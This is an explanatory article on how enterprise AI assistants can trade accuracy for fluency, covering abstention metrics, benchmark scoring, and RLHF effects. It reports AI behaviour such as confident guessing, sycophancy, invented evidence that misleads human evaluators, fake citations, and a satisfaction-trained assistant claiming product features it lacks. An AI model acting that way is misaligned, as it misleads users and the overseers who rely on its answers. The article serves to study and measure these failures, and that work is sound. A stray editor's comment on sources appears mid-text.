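# Detecting when an enterprise AI assistant silently trades accuracy for fluency

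## What does it mean to trade accuracy for fluency?

An enterprise AI assistant is software that answers questions, summarises documents and drafts text for a firm's staff or customers. Employees use these assistants to look up a leave rule, condense a contract or prepare a reply to a complaint. The software is built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives.

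Firms and their suppliers often change these systems. They swap in a newer model, rewrite the instructions, or drop a check to shorten the wait. Such a change can make more of the answers wrong while leaving them as readable as before, or more so. When nothing alerts the user, the change is a silent trade. Detecting one requires comparing two versions of the assistant, so it helps to know first which parts can change.

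### From question to log

Suppose an employee asks an enterprise assistant, "Can I claim a taxi from the airport after ten at night?" In many such assistants, software first searches the firm's own documents, and the model then uses the results to write its answer. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

*Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) describes how it works in an assistant for the Rubin astronomical observatory in Chile. The software converts the question into a vector embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of stored document fragments. It then sends the question and the closest matching fragments to the model. The developers also gave the model a standing instruction to base its answer on these fragments and to say when they do not contain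 enough information. In the taxi example, the model would receive a paragraph or two of the travel policy along with the question.

*AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Weeger, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) separates a basic stage, which only retrieves documents and generates an answer, from an enterprise stage. The enterprise stage adds access control (the search reaches only documents that the employee may read), filters against inappropriate requests, rewording of unclear questions, verification of the answer, and monitoring. A firm can start with the basic stage and add the rest later, so two assistants may look alike on screen even though only one checks its answers before showing them. The filters, rewording and verification each require another call to a language model, which lengthens the wait and gives firms an obvious reason to leave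 them out.

Other checks are fixed rules that run outside the model. The chatbot design in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) uses such rules to check citations. A rule can confirm that the travel policy has a section 4.2, but it is harder to check whether that section supports the sentence about taxis.

The answer then goes to the employee and a record of it goes into the log. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a response depends on the prompt, the retrieved context, the prompt template (the fixed wording around the user's question) and the model configuration, and the record must capture all four. For the retrieved context, that means recording which fragments the search returned, which documents they came from, their similarity scores and the access filter used.

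### The basic terms

The examples below come from an imaginary office.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How smooth, coherent and complete an answer reads, whatever its truth | A tidy paragraph on parental leave gives the wrong number of weeks |
| Accuracy | The share of all questions that the assistant answers correctly | Staff ask 100 questions about expenses and get 76 right answers: 76% |
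| Error rate | The share of all questions that get a wrong answer; an abstention is not an error | Four of those 100 questions get a wrong limit or deadline: 4% |
| Abstention | Declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for what is missing | "I can't find a rule on upgrades. Which country are you travelling to?" |
| Coverage | The share of questions that the assistant answers at all | It answers 80 of the 100, rightly or wrongly: 80% |
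| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right | Of the answers marked "90% sure", nine in ten turn out right |
| Retrieval | Fetching a firm's documents and giving them to the model as the basis for its answer | The search finds two pages of the travel policy |
| Groundedness | Whether the documents given to the model support each claim in its answer | The answer gives a hotel limit of €150, and so does the retrieved page |
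| AI judge | A language model used to grade another model's answers | A second model marks contract summaries against a lawyer's notes |
| Reference set | A fixed list of questions with answers checked by experts | The payroll team keeps 300 questions with verified answers |
| Escalation | Passing a question or a doubtful answer to a person | A question about dismissal goes to a personnel officer |
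| Silent trade | A change that keeps or improves fluency or speed, raises the error rate, and gives the user no sign of it | After an update the assistant stops admitting doubt, and wrong answers on sick pay double |

An assistant can have one of these properties without another. If the search returns last year's travel policy, an answer can be fully grounded in that document and still be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that is always wrong, and always states 0% confidence, has no calibration error.

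SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions, is a public example of a reference set. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an AI judge compares the model's answer with the known answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". OpenAI estimates that even this carefully built set has an inherent error rate of about 3%.

### Making errors, writing them well, and trading

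Complaints about AI assistants often conflate three claims: that an assistant makes errors, that its errors read well, and that it makes more errors than it otherwise would because somebody favoured something else, such as speed or a readiness to answer. Only the third describes a trade, and it needs different evidence from the other two.

When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were specific and wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context. This is good evidence that chatbots make fluent errors, but not that they traded accuracy for fluency, because we can't tell from it whether an earlier version or another setting would have done better. An assistant could get a tenth of all questions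 wrong for years without having given up any accuracy for fluency.

A change in style also doesn't show that a model has traded accuracy for fluency. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to base models and to versions that developers had trained further to be helpful and polished. They kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the further-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. This well-matched comparison shows that the further training altered the writing. But Anand and colleagues did not check whether the texts were true, so the error rate may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

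To show a trade, a tester has to put the same questions to two versions or settings, grade both sets of answers, and find that the error rate rose while fluency, speed or coverage held or improved. To show what caused the trade, the tester must also change one thing at a time, and the four items in the log are useful here too. If the firm replaced the model and the document index in the same week, a before-and-after comparison can show that errors increased but not why.

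Kalai and colleagues ran this kind of test on SimpleQA. They added a consistency check to four models. Each model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree, and the system abstains if they do not. The table gives the results with and without the check. The error rates were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Accuracy with check | Accuracy without | Error rate with check | Error rate without |
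|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 71% | 9% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 49% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 36% | 49% | 15% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 37% | 20% | 30% |

Each pair of figures shows the benefit of a check when read from right to left, and the effect of removing one when read from left to right. A firm that removed the check would save two model calls on every question and its accuracy would rise, but with GPT-5 its error rate would triple. These are trivia questions chosen to be hard, so the sizes will differ for questions about taxis, but the same comparison applies.

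### Two versions and a thousand questions

In a hypothetical example, a firm asks two versions of its assistant 1,000 questions from its reference set. Version A abstains when in doubt, while Version B answers every question.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 840 |
| Wrong | 40 | 160 |
| Abstained | 200 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 84% |
| Error rate | 4% | 16% |
| Coverage | 80% | 100% |
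| Right, as a share of answers given | 95% | 84% |

B has higher accuracy but four times the errors. In everyday use, "accurate" usually refers to the bottom row, the share of the assistant's answers that were true, and by that measure B is plainly worse. Technical accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer. The definition of a silent trade is therefore based on the error rate.

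Which version the firm should prefer depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3, then A scores 760 − 3 × 40 = 640, and B scores 840 − 3 × 160 = 360. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, A still leads, by 720 to 680. The two tie when the penalty is two thirds of a point, and B is better when it is smaller.

Looking at a single question gives the same result. If the chance of being right is *p* and the penalty for an error is *L*, then answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Suppose B gives the same answers as A to the 800 questions A answered. Then 80 of B's other 200 answers are right and 120 are wrong, a success rate of 40%. That is far below 75% and exactly the threshold for a penalty of two thirds.

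So the trade can be sensible. B may do very well for questions about the canteen's opening hours, but a wrong notice period in a dismissal letter can do far more harm than three right answers do good. The firm has to decide how heavily to weigh a wrong answer against a right one, because no benchmark contains that figure. A and B could also be one model at two settings. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists a measure that calculates coverage and error rate at every possible threshold for answering and averages the error rates.

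Real models show the same pattern, more severely. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When they added an instruction to each question saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Each extra right answer came with nearly ten more wrong ones. The older model o4-mini guessed without that instruction, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong.

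OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives somewhat different figures for the two models on the same question set. The smaller GPT-5 model got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The contrast between the models remains, but results for nominally the same model differed by five or six points between two test runs. A firm should therefore run both versions itself, under one set-up, and not compare its own result with a published one.

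Published error figures also use different denominators. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions built at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, defines a "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get fully right. By that formula, A has a rate of 17% and B has a rate of 100%, although B is wrong on only 16% of the questions. On the Artificial Analysis test, GPT-5 at its high setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but answered only about 31% wrongly.

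A ranking by accuracy alone does not show this difference. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the current version of this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A buyer cannot tell from that rank how often either model guesses when it does not know the answer.

### Why B pleases, and why nobody notices

A answers 200 of the 1,000 questions with some form of "I don't know", and the user notices each of these failures at once. B has no such visible failures. A's 40 wrong answers and B's 160 look like right ones, and most users asked because they did not know the answer. A satisfaction survey at the end of each conversation might therefore record 800 apparently good answers from A and 1,000 from B. The true gap is probably smaller, because real users catch some errors and some will respect an honest refusal, but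 the survey would still favor B, which gives four times as many wrong answers.

An AI judge may also score "I don't know" below a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues cite WildBench, a test in which language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors.

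The move from A to B is silent because B delivers its 200 additional answers in the same confident tone as the other 800. If B had marked them as doubtful, the firm would have the same totals, but users could have checked or escalated those answers. The firm's own figures may not reveal the change either, because coverage and accuracy are up and complaints about unhelpful replies are probably down. The error rate would reveal it, but nobody has an answer key in daily use, and estimating the rate from live traffic takes deliberate work.

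An assistant can trade accuracy for fluency without any intention in the model or any decision by the firm to accept more errors. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods, as an "unintended outcome" of how developers train and score models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward that a model receives in training for saying "I don't know", and found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A developer who sets that reward too low, or a manager who picks the version with the higher accuracy score, makes the trade, perhaps without knowing it.

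## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model that can continue any passage. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and, ideally, stops stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual way of scoring models afterwards favours those that guess. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, released their preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026.

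### Writing valid text is harder than recognising it

The proof starts with classifying texts as valid or invalid, which is an easier task than writing them. Every plausible text on a given subject belongs either to the set of valid texts, V, or to the set of errors, E. Half of the texts to classify come from the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are picked at random from E.

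Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues count a text as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly then sets a floor under its error rate when it writes:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

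The factor of two arises because the pile is half training data and half errors. If the model accepts an error, it must write that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile. Now suppose the model instead rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the training data, and so a twentieth of the pile. If the model is well fitted, about a tenth of its output consists of texts with probabilities no higher than 1/|E|. Valid texts can account for very little of that, at most |V|/|E| in total, so nearly all of that tenth must be errors.

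Both correction terms are usually small. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong replies than valid ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about half a percentage point. The second, δ, is the gap between the share of training text that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because a model that gave the texts above the threshold too little probability overall could improve its predictions by scaling up their probabilities. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. It concerns the model's internal probabilities at a single cut-off, not the confidence the model states in words.

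### Spelling and birthdays

The harder the sorting, the higher the floor. Spelling follows rules that recur in almost every sentence, so a good model can separate "Greetings" from "Greatings" nearly every time, and the floor vanishes. Birthdays follow no such rules, so a model can't work out a date from a name. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's summary for general readers compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the animals' birthdays, which no algorithm could do reliably, however advanced.

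For arbitrary facts like these, the floor can be estimated from the training data. Call a fact a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and let *sr* be the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method yields a base model for which

error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The last statistical term matters only for small collections. By the formula it takes off nearly 12 percentage points when *N* is a million, and half a point when *N* is a billion.

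A model could memorise facts seen once, but their share still predicts errors because it indicates how many facts the model never saw. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things met exactly once so far. If many birthdays turn up once in a large sample, many others probably never turned up, and the model has to guess those. A model can also get close to the error floor. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated method that memorises every answer it sees and guesses evenly on the rest, and its error rate is roughly the singleton rate.

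This explains how a model can write fluently about facts it doesn't know. Its training data contains the phrase "she was born on the ... of ..." millions of times, but a particular person's date of birth once or never. A firm's hotel limits and sick-pay deadlines are more like birthdays than spelling, because they are arbitrary and most have never appeared in public text. Unless retrieval supplies the right page, the model can write a fluent sentence about the hotel limit with no basis for the figure in it.

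Models also make errors when no fact is missing. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models read text in chunks, here probably D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but it cannot work out a birthday that nobody recorded.

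### Why post-training leaves the guesses in

The floor applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a table of questions and answers with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be calibrated in the proof's sense, and post-training does not have to preserve that calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its results closely before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, and less closely afterwards. The proof therefore explains why base models guess, but not why guessing continues after post-training.

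Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has any chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Even guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so abstaining is never the best reply under this rule, however uncertain the model is.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine of them, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a rubric that can score an abstention below a flawed answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four older tests. It adds that even a blind guess beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test, but when the model has to write out its own answer, guessing improves the score only if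 the model has some signal better than noise.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. As the example of Versions A and B showed, a model that loses *L* points for a wrong answer should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold climbs quickly as the penalty grows:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
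| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A tester can get the same effect without negative marks by paying for abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, answering pays when *p* exceeds *t*. Setting *t* to *L*/(1 + *L*) makes the two schemes equivalent. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula yields 3.)

Some American and Indian entrance examinations have penalized wrong answers for years. The new proposal is to state the penalty in each question, and to do so in mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests that few developers try to win. If the penalty isn't stated, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bolder one under others. Stating it means a single model can score best under all of them, by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and holding back when they do.

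### Four models at four penalties

Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models released in 2025: Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August), and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (both November). All four now have successors. They compared each model on its own with the same model plus the consistency check, in which it answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

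The table below applies the four penalties to the published results for questions that did not mention a scoring rule. Each cell gives the points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. The scores come from rounded percentages, so those in the bottom row could be off by about ten points.

| Penalty | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 → 61 | 49 → 42 | 49 → 36 | 37 → 34 |
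| 1 | 43 → 52 | 5 → 28 | 2 → 21 | 7 → 14 |
| 3 | −13 → 34 | −83 → 0 | −92 → −9 | −53 → −26 |
| 9 | −181 → −20 | −347 → −84 | −374 → −99 | −233 → −146 |

The check lowers every model's plain accuracy, shown in the top row, but improves every model's results in each of the other rows. A developer who looks only at accuracy would drop a safeguard that cuts the error rate by between a third and two thirds.

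*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises the experiment before testing the idea on other models. It reports that when the question stated the rule, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have outscored each of them. SimpleQA's questions are meant to be difficult, so low accuracy is expected, but the negative scores show that the models kept answering when their chance of being right was well below the stated threshold.

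Comparing o4-mini (April 2025) with GPT-5-mini (August 2025) helps separate willingness to guess from knowledge. The older model scored higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini caught up when Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, so it seems to know at least as much. It had trailed because it abstained on 63% of the questions. With one point deducted for each error, it would have led by about 51 points per 100 questions.

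### What the theorems assume

The mathematics is sound but relies on simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the training data contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. The singleton result also assumes that facts are independent of one another and that each has a single correct wording. Most of these assumptions probably make a base model's minimum error rate look lower than it is, because real training text contains falsehoods and real questions differ from it. The independence assumption may have the opposite effect, because many real facts can be partly inferred from others.

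Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also a simplification. An assistant can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a clarifying question, such as which country the employee is travelling to. Errors vary in severity, and a long summary may contain one or several. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and that the meaning of some questions is unclear without more context.

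Retrieval supplies missing facts, so the model needs to guess less often. But when the search finds no clear answer, a test that scores only right answers still rewards guessing over admitting that the documents don't contain one. An enterprise assistant tuned for accuracy on a reference set can still have this problem, however good its search is.

Others have argued that hallucination is inevitable whatever the incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no computable model can match the truth on every possible input, and also lists training on human approval as a source of false answers. OpenAI replies that a model can abstain when uncertain. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because an assistant that cannot answer every question correctly can still decline to answer some.

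### The objection from architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, always has to produce a next word, and that its confidence reflects how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model knows something. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, and no reward can teach it when the phrase is true. They conclude that only an outside system can prevent false answers, and offer their own, a "Licensing Oracle" that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any it cannot confirm.

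Part of this is right, and Kalai and colleagues would probably agree, since they prove that base models make errors even without any incentive to guess. The main question is whether a model has usable information about what it does not know. Without that information, better scoring can only make it abstain at random.

The evidence is against Ackermann and Emanuilov on this point. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It measured the margin between the strength of each model's top candidate for starting an answer and that of its top candidate for starting an abstention, before the model had written anything. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by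 chance. However, the answer candidate was still the stronger of the two on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. The components that push towards answering act in the earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Using a small added program to read these components gave the right choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than using the model's own margin. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise found that internal confidence predicted abstention in GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, even when the instructions set no threshold.

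So the models have a signal and underuse it, as one would expect if training had favoured answering. However, Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no answer or whose supporting document was missing, and these may be easier for a model to detect than an ordinary fact it never learned. Their improvement also came from a program added to the model, so Ackermann and Emanuilov's practical advice may still be sound even if their diagnosis is too strong.

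### From leaderboards to products

Showing that guessing raises leaderboard scores does not prove that leaderboards make products guess. OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed explanation is that they contribute indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, and those choices make the assistant that a firm buys more likely to guess.

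The last part of this route has experimental support. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards in reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while a reward that ranked "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer preserved it. Reward can therefore produce guessing, but correcting for this can go too far. *KARL* (2026) and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) both report models that learned to abstain on nearly everything when wrong answers were penalized more than abstention.

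The cause of guessing is harder to establish in released models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions to open models at successive stages of training and counted invented references. The rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models. This would be expected if training had favoured answers that look well supported. But the rise was not steepest under the conditions most likely to prompt invention, as Naboulsi had predicted before collecting any data. Models that had simply learned to follow instructions might also supply references on request, real or not. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

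GPT-5-mini was released when leaderboards still mainly rewarded accuracy, yet it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. Benchmarks may therefore encourage developers to build models that guess, but they don't force them to. Scoring is best seen as one well-supported cause of guessing among several, and nobody has measured how much of the guessing in commercial assistants it accounts for.

Stating the rule in the question is a less certain remedy than the four-model experiment suggests. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told a range of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, and explicitly telling them to use their own confidence to decide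 made almost no difference. The losses shrank considerably when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. For GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

Moon found that wording can affect abstention far more than stakes do. In 12 versions of small open models, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% should have raised abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have, and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Still, a firm that writes "only answer if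 you are 90% sure" into its assistant's instructions has no guarantee that the figure affects when the assistant abstains. The firm can check by running the same reference set with 50% in place of 90% and comparing which questions the assistant answers.

### What choosing by accuracy costs

A firm choosing between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini by accuracy on SimpleQA would have picked o4-mini. For every 1,000 such questions, it would have received 46 more right answers and 560 more wrong ones than with GPT-5-mini. That makes o4-mini the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good (46/560 is about 0.08), which is true of few questions about pay, contracts or safety.

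The same division works for any two versions of an assistant. The gain in right answers divided by the gain in wrong ones is the highest penalty per wrong answer at which the version that answers more often is still worth having. For removing the consistency check, that penalty is about 0.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, 0.4 with Grok 4, 0.3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.2 with GPT-5. The figures will differ on a firm's own questions with retrieval switched on, and a version with more knowledge may add right answers without adding wrong ones. A buyer can tell whether a version has more knowledge or just guesses more only if the supplier reports wrong answers and abstentions separately. An accuracy score merges the two, so a supplier can raise it by teaching the model more or by training it to guess instead of abstaining.

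<!-- Note for the editor: S13 and S16 (copies of the Nature article and its supplement) are not used here, because the researcher's question whether they may be used is still open. The theorems rest on the 2025 preprint (S14). The SimpleQA figures come from section 1 and from Moon's summary (S1), and the penalty table is calculated from section 1's figures. Section 1 draws on the same Nature article, so your decision affects it too. The models' release months are from general knowledge and need a check. -->

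## Does training for approval or warmth make answers less accurate?

Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the model to write more of the preferred kind. But people can reward only what they notice, and in a few minutes they can judge how an answer reads more easily than whether it is true. This training may therefore teach a model to write answers that look right, whether or not they are. Many firms also want a friendly assistant, and a model trained to be friendly may be slower to contradict users.

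### How ratings become a reward

Developers usually train for approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how much the assistant changes. The reward model is used because asking people to judge every practice reply would cost too much. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the reward model also inherits human weaknesses, such as a bias toward assertive or long replies.

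Training can enlarge such a weakness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. In the most common model of pairwise comparisons, the scores satisfy

odds that raters prefer reply A to reply B = e^(score of A − score of B)

and training, in the ideal case, changes the probability of each reply as follows:

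new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose an employee wrongly believes that the notice period is four weeks, and raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the mistake in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, each unit of β multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will then agree 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 5, so training can turn the raters' mild bias into a strong one. A more accurate model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would reach just 7% at β = 5.

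The general theorem covers any trait, including polish. Training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the replies the model could already write, those with the trait tend to have a higher exponential weight e^(β × score). So training for approval lowers accuracy only where wrong replies outscore right ones. If raters can tell right replies from wrong ones, the same training should raise accuracy. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, rewards that favoured agreement with false beliefs were common, and the size of this bias predicted which way a model's behaviour shifted.

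### Convincing answers and a faulty experiment

Wen and colleagues set out to show the effect with real people. In the question-answering task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer.

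For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
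|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The evaluators still used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazier. After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers with consistent arguments, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

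Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code behind this experiment and found that the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could score how an argument sounded but could not check it against the story. The model that wrote the answers received each story cut to 482 tokens (short chunks of text), from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o, asked to compare the full and shortened versions, classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

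They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Because they had also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and made the model reason before answering, they ran another test with these changes but without the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step had prevented that decline even without the story.

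Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They argued that people with a few minutes cannot check a long text against every answer either, and that shortening texts is common in training software, particularly where computing power is limited. They stand by their conclusion. However, the published paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the set-up as standard practice.

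The re-examination does not overturn all of the original evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the evaluators' mistakes still show how those models affected readers. They also did not retrain a model in the setting where acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although the reward model there was not given the story either. In the programming task, they found that the software had truncated about a third of the prompts, but they did not rerun the training.

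The experiment supports the claim that training for approval produces persuasive errors when neither the model nor the judge can see the evidence. It no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Firms can easily recreate the conditions for such errors. An employee who clicks "thumbs up" under an answer about travel expenses probably hasn't read the travel policy, and if retrieval fetched the wrong page, the model hasn't seen the policy either.

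### Training for satisfaction

A simpler experiment gives better evidence that rewarding user satisfaction can increase errors. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant built on the small model Llama-3-8b. The researchers set up three conditions, in which the assistant had information that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. They compared the assistant before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The bottom two rows of the table are averages over the three conditions, calculated from the published results.

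| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the feature when nothing is known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Claims the feature when the product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Makes a definite claim that its information contradicts or does not support | 18% | 53% |
| Treats the feature as unknown | 32% | 6% |

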